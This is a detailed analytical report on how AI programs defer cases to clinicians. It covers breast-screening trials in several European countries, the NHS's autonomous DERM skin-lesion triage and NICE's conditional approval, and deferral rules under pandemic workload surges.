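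Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with one that gave most weight to scans that radiologists were about as likely to read with AI as without it, given the scan's tag and who was reading it. This correction more than doubled the difference in cancers found. It also reversed the result on recalls. Before the correction, recalls were higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), probably because the radiologists who used it most recalled more women anyway. Several checks support the correction, but it can only account for causes that the researchers knew about and recorded, so a result that depends so heavily on it is weaker than one from a randomised trial. Vara funded the study and employed three of its authors.

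The design goes back to *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a simulation on stored German mammograms that Vara also funded. In that simulation the program did decide cases, clearing scans it was confident were normal and flagging those it was confident were suspicious. The rest were left to the radiologist's original reading. On data from two sites not used in its training, the program alone found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. The combination beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on cancers and 1.0 on healthy women, with the program correctly clearing 63% of scans by itself. As with CoDoC on British mammograms, a program that was weaker overall improved the result by deciding only some of the cases.

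The simulation favored the design in three ways. It compared the design with a single radiologist, whereas German screening uses two and a consensus meeting. It included only cancers that screening had found, so it left out any that the program and both radiologists missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net alert. In PRAIM they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw, and only follow-up will show how many of the alerts they dismissed pointed to real cancers.

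### Sweden: one reader or two

In MASAI, the Swedish trial, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score before they began. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were told to switch the marks on only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to recall any woman whose scan scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

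The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading, so the trial avoids PRAIM's selection problem. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings (61,248 versus 109,692) and found more cancers (338 versus 262). There were 772 false positives with AI and 765 without.

Gommers and colleagues later counted the interval cancers over two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18. The 12% reduction that ecancer reports is calculated correctly, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so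 the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. It is good evidence that, under this arrangement, most mammograms don't need a second reader.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding more at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With the AI group's 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if the AI had not prevented any interval cancers.

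The two groups should have contained about the same number of women with cancer, but screening with AI found 76 more cancers and was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Ordinary screening might have found some of the other 65 at the next round, in which case AI brought treatment forward by a year or two. Others might never have caused harm. The types of cancer found give some support to both explanations. The AI group had ten more triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive, and no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. If AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at the next screening.

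The trial cannot separate the effects of fewer readers, visible scores, marks on the image and the instruction about the top 1%, because the AI group got them all at once. No group had routing without marks, or marks with full double reading. Removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers, so radiologists probably found the extra ones because of the scores and marks, while the routing saved the time. If a clinic adopted only the routing, sending most scans to one radiologist without showing her scores or marks, it might find fewer cancers than it does now.

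Hernström and colleagues intended the AI's scores to make radiologists more alert on high-scoring scans, where cancer is more common, and slower to recall women with low-scoring ones. They suggest that radiologists' access to the AI's information may help explain why MASAI found so many more cancers than double reading, while two earlier studies that added AI to a single reader found only 4% to 5% more. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with scores in the top 1%, so they did not simply follow the scores.

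ecancer quotes Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final results, as saying that they do not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

### England: the program as second reader

A program could instead replace the second reader on nearly every scan. A person would still read each mammogram, and arbitrators would settle disagreements between that reader and the program. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system for this role on stored scans from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services.

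The program flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Of the women without cancer, the program correctly cleared 94.3% and the first reader 95.2%. The first two percentages look low because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The program flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

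Kelly and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the program had replaced the second reader. Human readings before arbitration would have fallen by 46% and arbitration readings would have risen by 60%, reducing total reader time by 32%. The program and one reader would have found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had caught, 35 of them invasive or high-grade in situ. The balance looks favourable, but in practice the gains would depend on arbitrators agreeing with the program when it alone had flagged a scan. The study didn't examine how people respond to the program's output, and the German radiologists rejected slightly more than half of their safety-net alerts.

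The team also ran the program for about two months at 12 screening sites in London, on 9,266 women, without letting it affect anyone's care. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team then raised the cut-off for flagging, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still above the human readers' 4.7%.

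Kelly and colleagues had set the original cut-off on scans about eight years old, and since then the services had acquired newer scanners and the radiologists had become more selective. In the stored data, the program flagged 10.9% of women on one newer scanner model and 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. Such a change, which leaves a once-suitable rule out of date, is usually called drift. If the program had been a live second reader, arbitrators would have spent those two weeks reviewing a large number of false alarms. Drift in the other direction would be more dangerous in a system that clears scans without a human reader, because there would be no sudden increase in work to alert staff.

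### Spain: no reader for low scores

A trial in Córdoba went furthest in removing radiologists from the reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported it in *Nature Medicine*, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results. The trial included 31,301 women and used version 1.7 of Transpara, as MASAI had. In its AI strategy, scans scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal and no radiologist read them, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This is deferral in the strict sense, with 36% of scans deferred to radiologists. The strategy cut readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768.

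Every scan also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, including 54 that ordinary reading missed. Ordinary reading found 198, including 24 that the AI strategy missed. Under the AI strategy, the program had cleared 11 of those 24 without a radiologist reading the scan, and radiologists with AI support missed the other 13. Nine of the 11 were in scans made by tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

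The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, with roughly 220 more women recalled to find 30 more cancers. This relative increase of nearly 15% exceeded the 5% that the trial's standard allowed. OncoDaily correctly calls this a failure, while AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* mistakenly reports that the increase met the standard.

The 54 extra cancers must have been found in the scans that people read with the AI's help, since a scan that nobody reads leads to no recall. Leaving the other scans unread saved time but missed 11 cancers. To find those 11, radiologists in the ordinary strategy did 39,834 readings of low-scoring scans, or about 3,600 for each cancer. The AI strategy found one cancer for every 100 readings.

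### One reader or none

Other data allow similar estimates of what a program would miss if it cleared scans by itself. In an early estimate, from *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, clearing scans scored 1 to 5 would have roughly halved the reading but missed 7% of the scans with cancer. Later figures are better, including Norwegian ones from *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, though the programs and the groups of women differ. The table shows how many cancers radiologists found in scans the program would have cleared.

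| Data | Scans the program would clear | Cancers found among them | Share of all cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 | 2.2% |
| Norway, scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 of 688 | 3.1% |
| Germany, radiologists with AI | 59.4% | 20 of 1,679 | 1.2% |
| Germany, radiologists without AI | 53.3% | 25 of 1,202 | 2.1% |
| Spain, scores 1 to 7 | 63.6% | 11 of 252 | 4.4% |

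These losses are small, and human reading of such scans does harm too. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably want to accept the losses in exchange for less reading and fewer recalls.

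But the table includes only cancers that someone found, and how many are found depends on how carefully people look. The two German rows may be an example. Radiologists with AI found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged normal, while those without it found 2.3 per 10,000 scans that the program would have tagged normal. The difference may mean nothing, because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. But we would also expect it if the tag made radiologists hurry. If it did, the German trade-off is less favourable than it seems, and a quick human glance at a scan already tagged normal is a weaker safeguard.

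No woman in any of these studies went without a human reader because of a low score. The German and Norwegian figures are calculations, and in Spain ordinary double reading caught the 11 cancers that the software had cleared. A screening service that adopted the Spanish strategy would give up double reading of the scans that the software clears. It would then find such cancers only when the women developed symptoms or came back for their next mammogram, unless it paid people to check a sample of the unread scans.

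A large randomised trial that counted interval cancers makes a strong case for varying the number of readers between one and two, although it was run in one country, with one program and mostly experienced radiologists. No such trial has tested having no reader at all. The Spanish study could not compare interval cancers because every woman went through both strategies. A trial would have to randomly assign women with low-scoring scans to one reader or none and follow them for at least two years. It would need to be very large, because for every 1,800 scans the program cleared in Spain, it missed only one cancer that ordinary reading could find.

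## Skin cancer referral in England: discharge without a dermatologist

Some hospitals in England discharge patients with suspected skin cancer when a program labels their mole benign, without a dermatologist looking at the case. This goes further than the breast-screening studies, where a low score never left a woman without a human reader.

### From the GP to the result

After the GP refers the patient with the worrying mole, she goes to an imaging clinic, where a photographer or healthcare assistant records her consent and medical history and photographs the mole through the magnifying lens. Staff also check whether DERM may assess the mole. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe how this worked at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. DERM may not assess a mole that is ulcerated,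 wider than the lens, under a nail, on a palm or sole, or partly hidden by hair or a tattoo, so these moles go to a dermatologist. In the company's NHS data, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible.

DERM then analyses the magnified image and gives the mole one of seven labels: three kinds of cancer, three lesser abnormalities, or benign. It picks the most dangerous possibility that crosses a preset threshold, even if something harmless is more likely, so its labels are poor diagnoses. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed DERM's first three months at a Manchester hospital. The label matched the laboratory's exact diagnosis in 91 of 318 biopsied lesions, while the dermatologists' diagnosis matched in 196. A deferral system can still work with inexact labels, because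 it only has to identify the lesions that are safe to clear. But a wrong label could sway the dermatologist who reads it.

If DERM gives any label other than benign, the case goes to a dermatologist, who may still discharge the patient from the images alone. If the label is benign and the site runs DERM autonomously, the patient leaves the urgent pathway without a specialist seeing the case. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* describes this as discharge "without validation by a dermatologist".

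A patient discharged without seeing a dermatologist may still have a skin condition that needs treatment. DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion, whereas a dermatologist would often have identified the problem and advised on it at the first appointment. She then has to go back to her GP or join the non-urgent queue, so DERM may partly move work from the urgent queue to the non-urgent one.

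### NICE's conditional approval

In May 2025, NICE agreed that NHS services could use DERM in this way for three years while the company gathers evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) requires services to monitor DERM's accuracy and to have a health professional review its decisions for people with black or brown skin. The company must report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not provide the evidence.

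NICE's committee had at first recommended only more research. After requests for a review, a panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments and would have recommended DERM if it had. The panel relied on the committee's existing findings, so the reversal reflects a greater tolerance for uncertainty rather than new data.

NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. It had two studies that compared them directly, but neither was designed to show that they were equally good. Helen Marsden, the first author of both, works for Skin Analytics. In the small study in which DERM caught 94.0% of cancers, dermatologists looking at photographs caught 97.0%. DERM's true sensitivity in that study could plausibly be as low as 84.7%, which most patients would find unacceptable. In the other study, DERM caught 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists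 seeing patients in person caught 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of the lesions that were not cancer, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists.

NICE was unsure whether DERM would free any time overall, partly because of the patients who move to the other queue. It was also unsure whether DERM would save money in places where dermatologists already sort referrals from photographs. Estimates of the share of harmless lesions those dermatologists clear range from 35% to 84.3%, and whether DERM saves money there depends heavily on the true figure.

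### The evidence on missed cancers

Most of the evidence comes from Skin Analytics' monitoring of its own product. Thomas and colleagues include Skin Analytics staff, and the company's *Autonomous AI* names Lucy Thomas as a member of the company's clinical advisory board. None of the Manchester researchers lists the company as an employer. In both teams' figures below, a cancer counts as caught only if DERM labelled it as cancer.

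| Source | Lesions with a known outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data from NHS services, 2020–2023 (NICE) | 27,747 | 97% | not given |
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 5,344, including 902 cancers | 96.6% | 43.5% |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 3,227, including 248 cancers | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 353, all biopsied | 95.3% | 21% |

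The newer version of DERM mislabelled two of the 248 cancers, and both still went to a dermatologist because it labelled neither benign. But Thomas and colleagues accepted a dermatologist's opinion as proof that a lesion was harmless, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist missed would count as a correct clearance. In a commentary on the paper, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised the possibility of bias. In their *Response*, Thomas and colleagues conceded part of the point about attrition, the loss of cases before their outcome is established, but denied that it substantially undermined the results.

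The Manchester figures are limited in a different way, because Earnshaw and colleagues counted only lesions that somebody thought worth a biopsy. These are the hard cases, so the low specificity doesn't describe DERM's performance on all referrals. Dermatologists had a lower sensitivity than DERM, at 88.5%, because they listed something else as the most likely diagnosis for some of the cancers. They still sent every one of these lesions for biopsy, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have missed those cancers.

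A dermatologist checked every proposed discharge in the study. Among 311 cases in which DERM had offered a diagnosis and a dermatologist reviewed the images, four patients had cancer although DERM had called their lesions benign, and without the review they would have been sent home. Three had basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one had a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous.

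The specificity of 73.3% in the example at the start of this report overstates how much DERM would reduce workload. The company's economic model used a specificity of 42%, from real-world data, and assumed that 81% of patients are eligible. On those figures, DERM would discharge about 320 of every 1,000 patients, close to NHS England's estimate of 30%. With a specificity of 73.3%, it would discharge nearly 560, far more than any site has reported.

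### Why a 99.5% rule-out rate is less impressive than it sounds

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's headline figure, that DERM rules out skin cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. This is a negative predictive value, the share of lesions cleared by DERM that are free of cancer. A discharged patient would want to know this figure, but it also depends on how common cancer is among the people tested.

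A hypothetical test catches 95% of cancers and clears 70% of harmless lesions. It is used on two groups of 1,000 lesions, one in which 6% are cancers, as in urgent referrals, and another in which 40% are.

| | 6% cancer | 40% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 60 | 400 |
| Cancers the test clears by mistake | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless lesions it clears | 658 | 420 |
| Negative predictive value | 658 / 661 = 99.5% | 420 / 440 = 95.5% |
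| Value if everyone went home untested | 94% | 60% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns and misses one cancer in 20. The 99.5% in the first column is high mostly because 94% of the patients had no cancer. The Manchester study reports a negative predictive value of only 85%, but its error rates imply that about 42% of the biopsied lesions were cancers, which lowers that value.

Negative predictive value is higher when a disease is rarer. About 3% of the lesions in Birmingham and West Suffolk were melanomas, so clearing every lesion would have been right about melanoma 97% of the time. A 2024 report by Edge Health for NHS England put DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma at 99.8% and that of dermatologists seeing patients in person at 98.9%. According to Stanciuc, melanoma was about equally common in the two groups, so prevalence doesn't explain the gap. DERM missed two melanomas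 per 1,000 lesions it cleared, and the dermatologists missed 11. Part of DERM's advantage may come from clearing only the safest lesions, where errors are rare.

Sensitivity is a better measure of the harm to patients as a whole. The company says DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and has found more than 25,000. If both figures are right, it has missed roughly 500, although second readers will have caught some of those.

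### Second reads, and when a site may stop them

NHS England recommends that hospitals introduce DERM in stages. A new site should consider starting with second reads, and can move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* interprets this as confidence that staff take good photographs and apply the exclusions properly. On that reading, the first stage tests how well the clinic uses DERM and assumes the program is accurate.

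NHS England's response doesn't specify the number of cases or the error rate at which a site should feel confident. A few months of second reads can reveal bad photography but little about missed cancers. If 0.5% of the cases DERM proposes to discharge are cancers, a site that checked 300 of those cases would have a 22% chance of finding no cancers, even if its readers never missed one.

The evidence on what second readers add is mixed. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, they overturned 583 discharges proposed by the older version of DERM, and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. They overturned 734 proposed by the newer version, and none of those patients had skin cancer. Manchester's four cancers came later, from November 2024 onwards, so the newer version's results in Birmingham and West Suffolk do not settle how much second readers add.

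NHS England says the second read should continue throughout the three years for people with black or brown skin, because of a lack of data rather than a measured failure. NICE heard that Black and Asian patients account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, and the two comparisons it relied on included almost nobody with black skin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on skin of the two darkest types on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, a standard scale of skin colour. DERM correctly referred the one invasive cancer and the two precancerous lesions among them. A program that missed half of all cancers in dark skin would still have a 50% chance of catching that one cancer. NICE has since seen further company data, again with no missed cancers, but still considers the numbers too small.

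The rule takes little extra work to follow. Skin Analytics says that when DERM would discharge a patient with one of these skin types, its platform automatically sends the patient to a clinician instead. The company says this typically affects 2% to 4% of patients. It is less clear how much the rule protects them, because the company also told NICE that health professionals are less accurate on darker skin too. The rule also raises the wider question of whether it is fair to apply different rules to different groups.

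### The dermatologists' objection

The British Association of Dermatologists says that every patient should have some input from a dermatologist. The Manchester cancers support this view. So does the possibility that a patient has a painful inflammatory disease, which DERM can't diagnose. A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can also examine the rest of their skin and find a cancer that nobody photographed, though NICE's experts admitted that clinics are currently too busy to do this.

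Skin Analytics answered the Association in two public letters. In the second, *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), the company argued that people with cancer wait longer if dermatologists must look at every harmless mole. It reported that 11% of urgent skin cancer referrals, or 17,454 patients, waited more than four weeks for a first assessment in the last quarter of 2022, and that referrals were growing by more than 11% a year. Longer waits also affect people with cancer outside the urgent queue, because about a quarter of melanomas are found among non-urgent referrals, according to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*.

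This is a good reply to anyone who wants every patient seen in person. It is a weaker reply to anyone who wants a dermatologist to review photographs, which also counts as "some input" and takes less time. By the company's own figures, a case takes about 20 minutes in person, 10 minutes from photographs, and 5 minutes when a doctor reviews DERM's output.

For a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals, Skin Analytics estimates that second reads add about £60,000 in costs and 900 dermatologist appointments. NICE cites an estimate that they could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If those referrals included 600 cancers, second reads would catch up to 18 more, each requiring at least £3,300 and 50 appointments. Many people would think that worthwhile for a melanoma, but the 50 appointments might do more good elsewhere if the cancer is a basal cell carcinoma that the patient would probably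 bring back to her GP within the year. This rough calculation assumes the company's figures are right, and nobody has shown that the freed appointments go to people with undiagnosed cancer. An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research body, found that dropping the second read slightly reduced costs and slightly improved health at every site, but inconsistent data left the study "broadly inconclusive".

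Patients' preferences depend on the alternative. Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI than wait* reports a company survey of 268 patients, in which 62% preferred a computer to waiting weeks for a dermatologist. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports a study of more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public. Participants cared most about not missing cancers, and preferred tools that left them in contact with a clinician. That study concerned GP surgeries, where the wait for a specialist is a less immediate issue.

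### Wider use in 2026

Thomas also led the largest study of autonomous use so far, presented at a European dermatology congress in autumn 2026. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that 8,391 patients at two hospital sites went through the autonomous pathway, and 86% consented to a decision by DERM alone. After exclusions, DERM discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, and dermatologists reviewing photographs discharged roughly another quarter. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in ordinary face-to-face care.

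The researchers estimate a 62% gain in clinical capacity compared with seeing everyone in person, but much of that gain would come from using photographs, even without DERM. HealthDay gives an exact figure for clinician time saved (2,851 hours) but describes false negatives only as "rare", and says the researchers identified no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. When nobody checks a discharge, a missed cancer comes to light only if the patient returns, and if the cancer grows slowly, that may happen after the study ends.

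Deployment is outpacing this evidence. Twenty-five NHS trusts already use DERM, and all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region will start using it from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. The company's modelling suggests the region could save 13,500 consultant hours a year. In June the company announced DERM Zero, a version that works from an ordinary smartphone photograph without the magnifying lens. Skin Analytics (2026) proposes it for pharmacies and GP surgeries, where more of the moles will be harmless, so the negative predictive value will look even better.

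NICE's three years end in May 2028, when it will review the evidence and may change its recommendation. It advised hospitals to consider this when agreeing contract lengths. The three-year rollout in the South East runs past that date, until autumn 2029. Skin Analytics says that it alone must produce the evidence and that individual hospitals need take part only if they agree to, although NHS England asks trusts to help collect the data.

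## Referral to specialists during a pandemic

England's shortage of dermatologists built up over years, but a pandemic can create a shortage of specialists within weeks, as more patients need them and some fall ill or move to other wards. Patients may also have a disease that is missing from the program's training data. A deferral rule set in normal times will then send specialists more cases than they can read, and its estimates of whether the program or a specialist will get a case right may be out of date.

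### The price of a specialist's hour

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the machine and the clinician made 54 errors in total when she read all 100 hard scans. Suppose a surge leaves her time for only 40. The machine reads the other 60 and gets 18 of them wrong, so the total rises to about 65 errors (12 + 30 + 18 + 4.8). The machine errs on 30% of hard scans and she errs on 12%, so each extra one she reads would prevent 0.18 errors on average. At ten scans an hour, another hour of her time would prevent 1.8 errors. Before the surge, another hour would have prevented none, because she had already read every hard scan and does no better than the machine on the medium ones.

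Economists call this value a shadow price, and the penalty for asking the expert should rise and fall with it. Suppose the machine errs on 45% of the 40 hardest scans and 20% of the other 60, which still averages 30%, while the clinician errs on 12% of both. Her reading prevents an average of 0.33 errors on each of the hardest scans and 0.08 on each of the others. In normal times, a penalty of 0.05 sends her all 100. In the surge, the hospital should raise the penalty to between 0.08 and 0.33 so that only the 40 hardest reach her. The total is then about 59 errors. If the hospital leaves the penalty at 0.05, all 100 scans join her queue, she reads whichever 40 come first, and the total is back at about 65.

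A deferral rule with better information about uncertainty can also reduce the demand for specialists. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) compared two rules for finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, but the one that took account of uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, while the other deferred 69%. During a surge, that difference could determine whether the system works, though it would hardly matter in a quiet month.

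### When the specialist is overloaded

A clinician who reads too many scans will probably start to make mistakes. In the earlier example, the hard scans are all alike and the machine is wrong on 30% of them. Suppose each scan the clinician reads beyond 40 raises her error rate on all the hard scans she reads by 0.3 percentage points, because she hurries through the whole pile.

| Hard scans she reads | Her error rate on them | Total errors in 1,000 scans |
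|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72.0 |
| 40 | 12% | 64.8 |
| 50 | 15% | 64.5 |
| 80 | 24% | 67.2 |
| 100 | 30% | 72.0 |

The hospital should stop sending scans to the specialist once she has 50. Between 50 and 100, she still reads each scan more accurately than the machine, but each additional scan causes more mistakes on her other scans than it prevents. At 100, she is no more accurate than the machine, so deferral no longer helps. A rule that only compares her accuracy with the machine's would keep sending her scans past 50. The numbers are invented, but the two stopping points will differ wherever extra cases make a specialist worse at all of her work.

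*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tested a deferral rule that tracks changes in an expert's accuracy, using chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week. The rule left more cases with the machine as the radiologist tired, while an ordinary deferral rule kept deferring at an almost constant rate. A hospital would first have to measure the decline in accuracy, and in a surge the true diagnoses may arrive too late to do so.

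### Sharing cases among several experts

Most hospitals have several specialists, who differ in their strengths and in how many cases they can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for dividing cases among such a team.

1. They train a classifier on past cases to estimate how likely each possible answer is.
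2. They train a second model to estimate how likely a given expert is to be right on a given case. One model covers the whole team, with the expert's identity as an input, so each past case needs an answer from only one expert.
3. They split incoming work into batches, such as a day's cases, and enter how many cases each expert can take from that batch.
4. An optimisation program searches for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions. If $A_{i,a}$ is 1 when option $a$ decides case $i$ and 0 otherwise, it maximises

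$$\sum_i\sum_a \hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{i,a},$$

where each case gets exactly one decision and no expert exceeds her limit. The options are the experts and the machine's possible answers. When some errors matter more than others, the first two steps give the costlier cases more weight in training.

The program considers the whole batch together because assigning cases one at a time can use up the best expert on a patient whom another doctor would diagnose almost as well. Suppose two doctors can each take one more patient. Dr A has a 95% chance of being right about the first patient and 90% about the second. Dr B's chances are 90% and 60%. If each patient in turn goes to the best doctor available, A takes the first and B the second, for 1.55 expected correct diagnoses. Giving the first patient to B and the second to A raises the total to 1.80.

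The limits enter only at the third step, so a hospital could change them every morning, as doctors fall ill or return, without retraining anything. This makes the method well suited to a surge in principle, but the evidence for it comes from bank fraud. Alves and colleagues simulated teams of nine fraud analysts reviewing suspicious account applications, and report that the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better in five of six scenarios than its closest rival, which gives each case to the highest-scoring expert with room left. In the sixth, where the second model could not predict which analysts would be right, the method did no better than assigning cases at random.

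The same failure could happen in hospitals facing a new disease. The method could learn from about 2,900 past decisions by each simulated analyst, and no doctor has such a record in the first weeks of a pandemic. The method can also be unfair to the best doctor. If it sends her the hardest cases, her error rate goes up, and an annual review may count that against her. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every expert some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply data for retraining.

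### Deferring into a queue

Patients arrive at an emergency department one by one, and those who need a specialist may have to wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out when a program should add a case to a queue where others are already waiting. The program is a language model that gives an answer with a confidence level. Accepting a wrong answer costs $c_e$. Deferring incurs a fee for the expert's time, and every case in the queue adds a further cost for each period it waits.

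The program should defer when

$$c_e\,(1-h)>M(b),$$

where $h$ is the model's chance of being right at that confidence level and $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more case to a queue of length $b$. That cost includes the expert's fee, the new case's own wait and the delay it causes to later cases. It grows with the queue, so the model needs less and less confidence to keep a case. In their main experiment an error costs 1, the expert's fee is 0.25, waiting costs 0.03 per period, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in each period. In the last period, when no more cases will arrive, these figures imply that the program should defer answers with less than a 69% chance of being right if the queue is empty. With four cases waiting, the threshold drops to 35%, and with seven it drops to 9%. In earlier periods it is never higher than this and usually lower, because cases still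 to come would have to wait too.

The program must also estimate how reliable the model's confidence is, and it can check an answer only if it defers the case and an expert reviews it. A short run of correct answers could make the estimate too high, and the program would then stop deferring and get no evidence to correct it. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it defers more at first and less as checked answers accumulate. This caution helped on a set of medical exam questions. When all 20 of a model's attempts at a question agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller. A rule that took such agreement at face value incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method.

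The study models experts as always right, however long the queue, so it leaves out the overload shown in the table above. Overload would be a second reason for the program to defer less as the queue grows. It would also make the checked answers less reliable while the program is learning from them.

### What hospitals did during COVID-19

There appears to be no published account of a learned deferral system that routed COVID-19 patients in practice, though a hospital may have used one without reporting it. The closest deployment was at five emergency departments of the Johns Hopkins health system in the United States. Hinson, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system*, describe a program that gave each patient with known or suspected COVID-19 a risk level from 1 to 10 and showed it to the clinician deciding whether to admit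 the patient or send them home. The program only advised the clinician, who made every decision.

The share of the highest-risk patients who died within 24 hours fell from 6.7% before clinicians could see the program's risk levels to 2.9% afterwards. This is weak evidence that the program helped, because doctors were learning to treat the disease over the same period and the study had no randomised control group. The program also became less accurate as conditions changed. On past patients, it had a 91% chance of ranking someone who would soon need critical care above someone who would not. On new patients, before clinicians saw its output, this fell to 85%. Meanwhile, the share of patients who tested positive rose from under 7% to over 17%.

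*Identifying the Perceived Severity of Patient-Generated Telemedical Queries Regarding COVID* describes a telephone hotline chatbot, developed by Lai and colleagues, that comes closer to deferral in form. It questioned callers about their symptoms and used logical rules to determine who needed to speak to a health worker. It had no learned deferral rule, and it is unclear whether it ever handled real calls. Other systems with similar names served different purposes. In *CT-based COVID-19 Triage* (2020), triage means setting the order in which a radiologist reads scans. In *CPAS*, Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) report deploying a system with NHS Digital in the UK to forecast how many beds and other resources hospitals would need.

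A deferral rule needs a reliable estimate of how often the machine is wrong, and few of the many prediction models built for covid-19 could provide one. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, had assessed 66 models by April 2020. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none. Some studies had left out patients who were still in hospital when the data ended, which distorts estimates of who survives. Many had very little data. One diagnostic model was based on 132 patients, 26 of whom had the disease. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) narrowed 2,212 search results to 61 studies of models that used chest X-rays and CT scans, and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

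Li, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and mitigating bias in algorithms used to manage patients*, tested simple models of this kind for unequal treatment by sex, race and age, using records of about 21,800 infected patients at NYU Langone hospitals. The models predicted admission, the need for a ventilator, and death. In six of the nine comparisons, the model identified a larger share of the patients at risk in one group than in another. A model predicting who would need a ventilator identified 39% of such patients aged 62 or over, but only 22% of younger ones.

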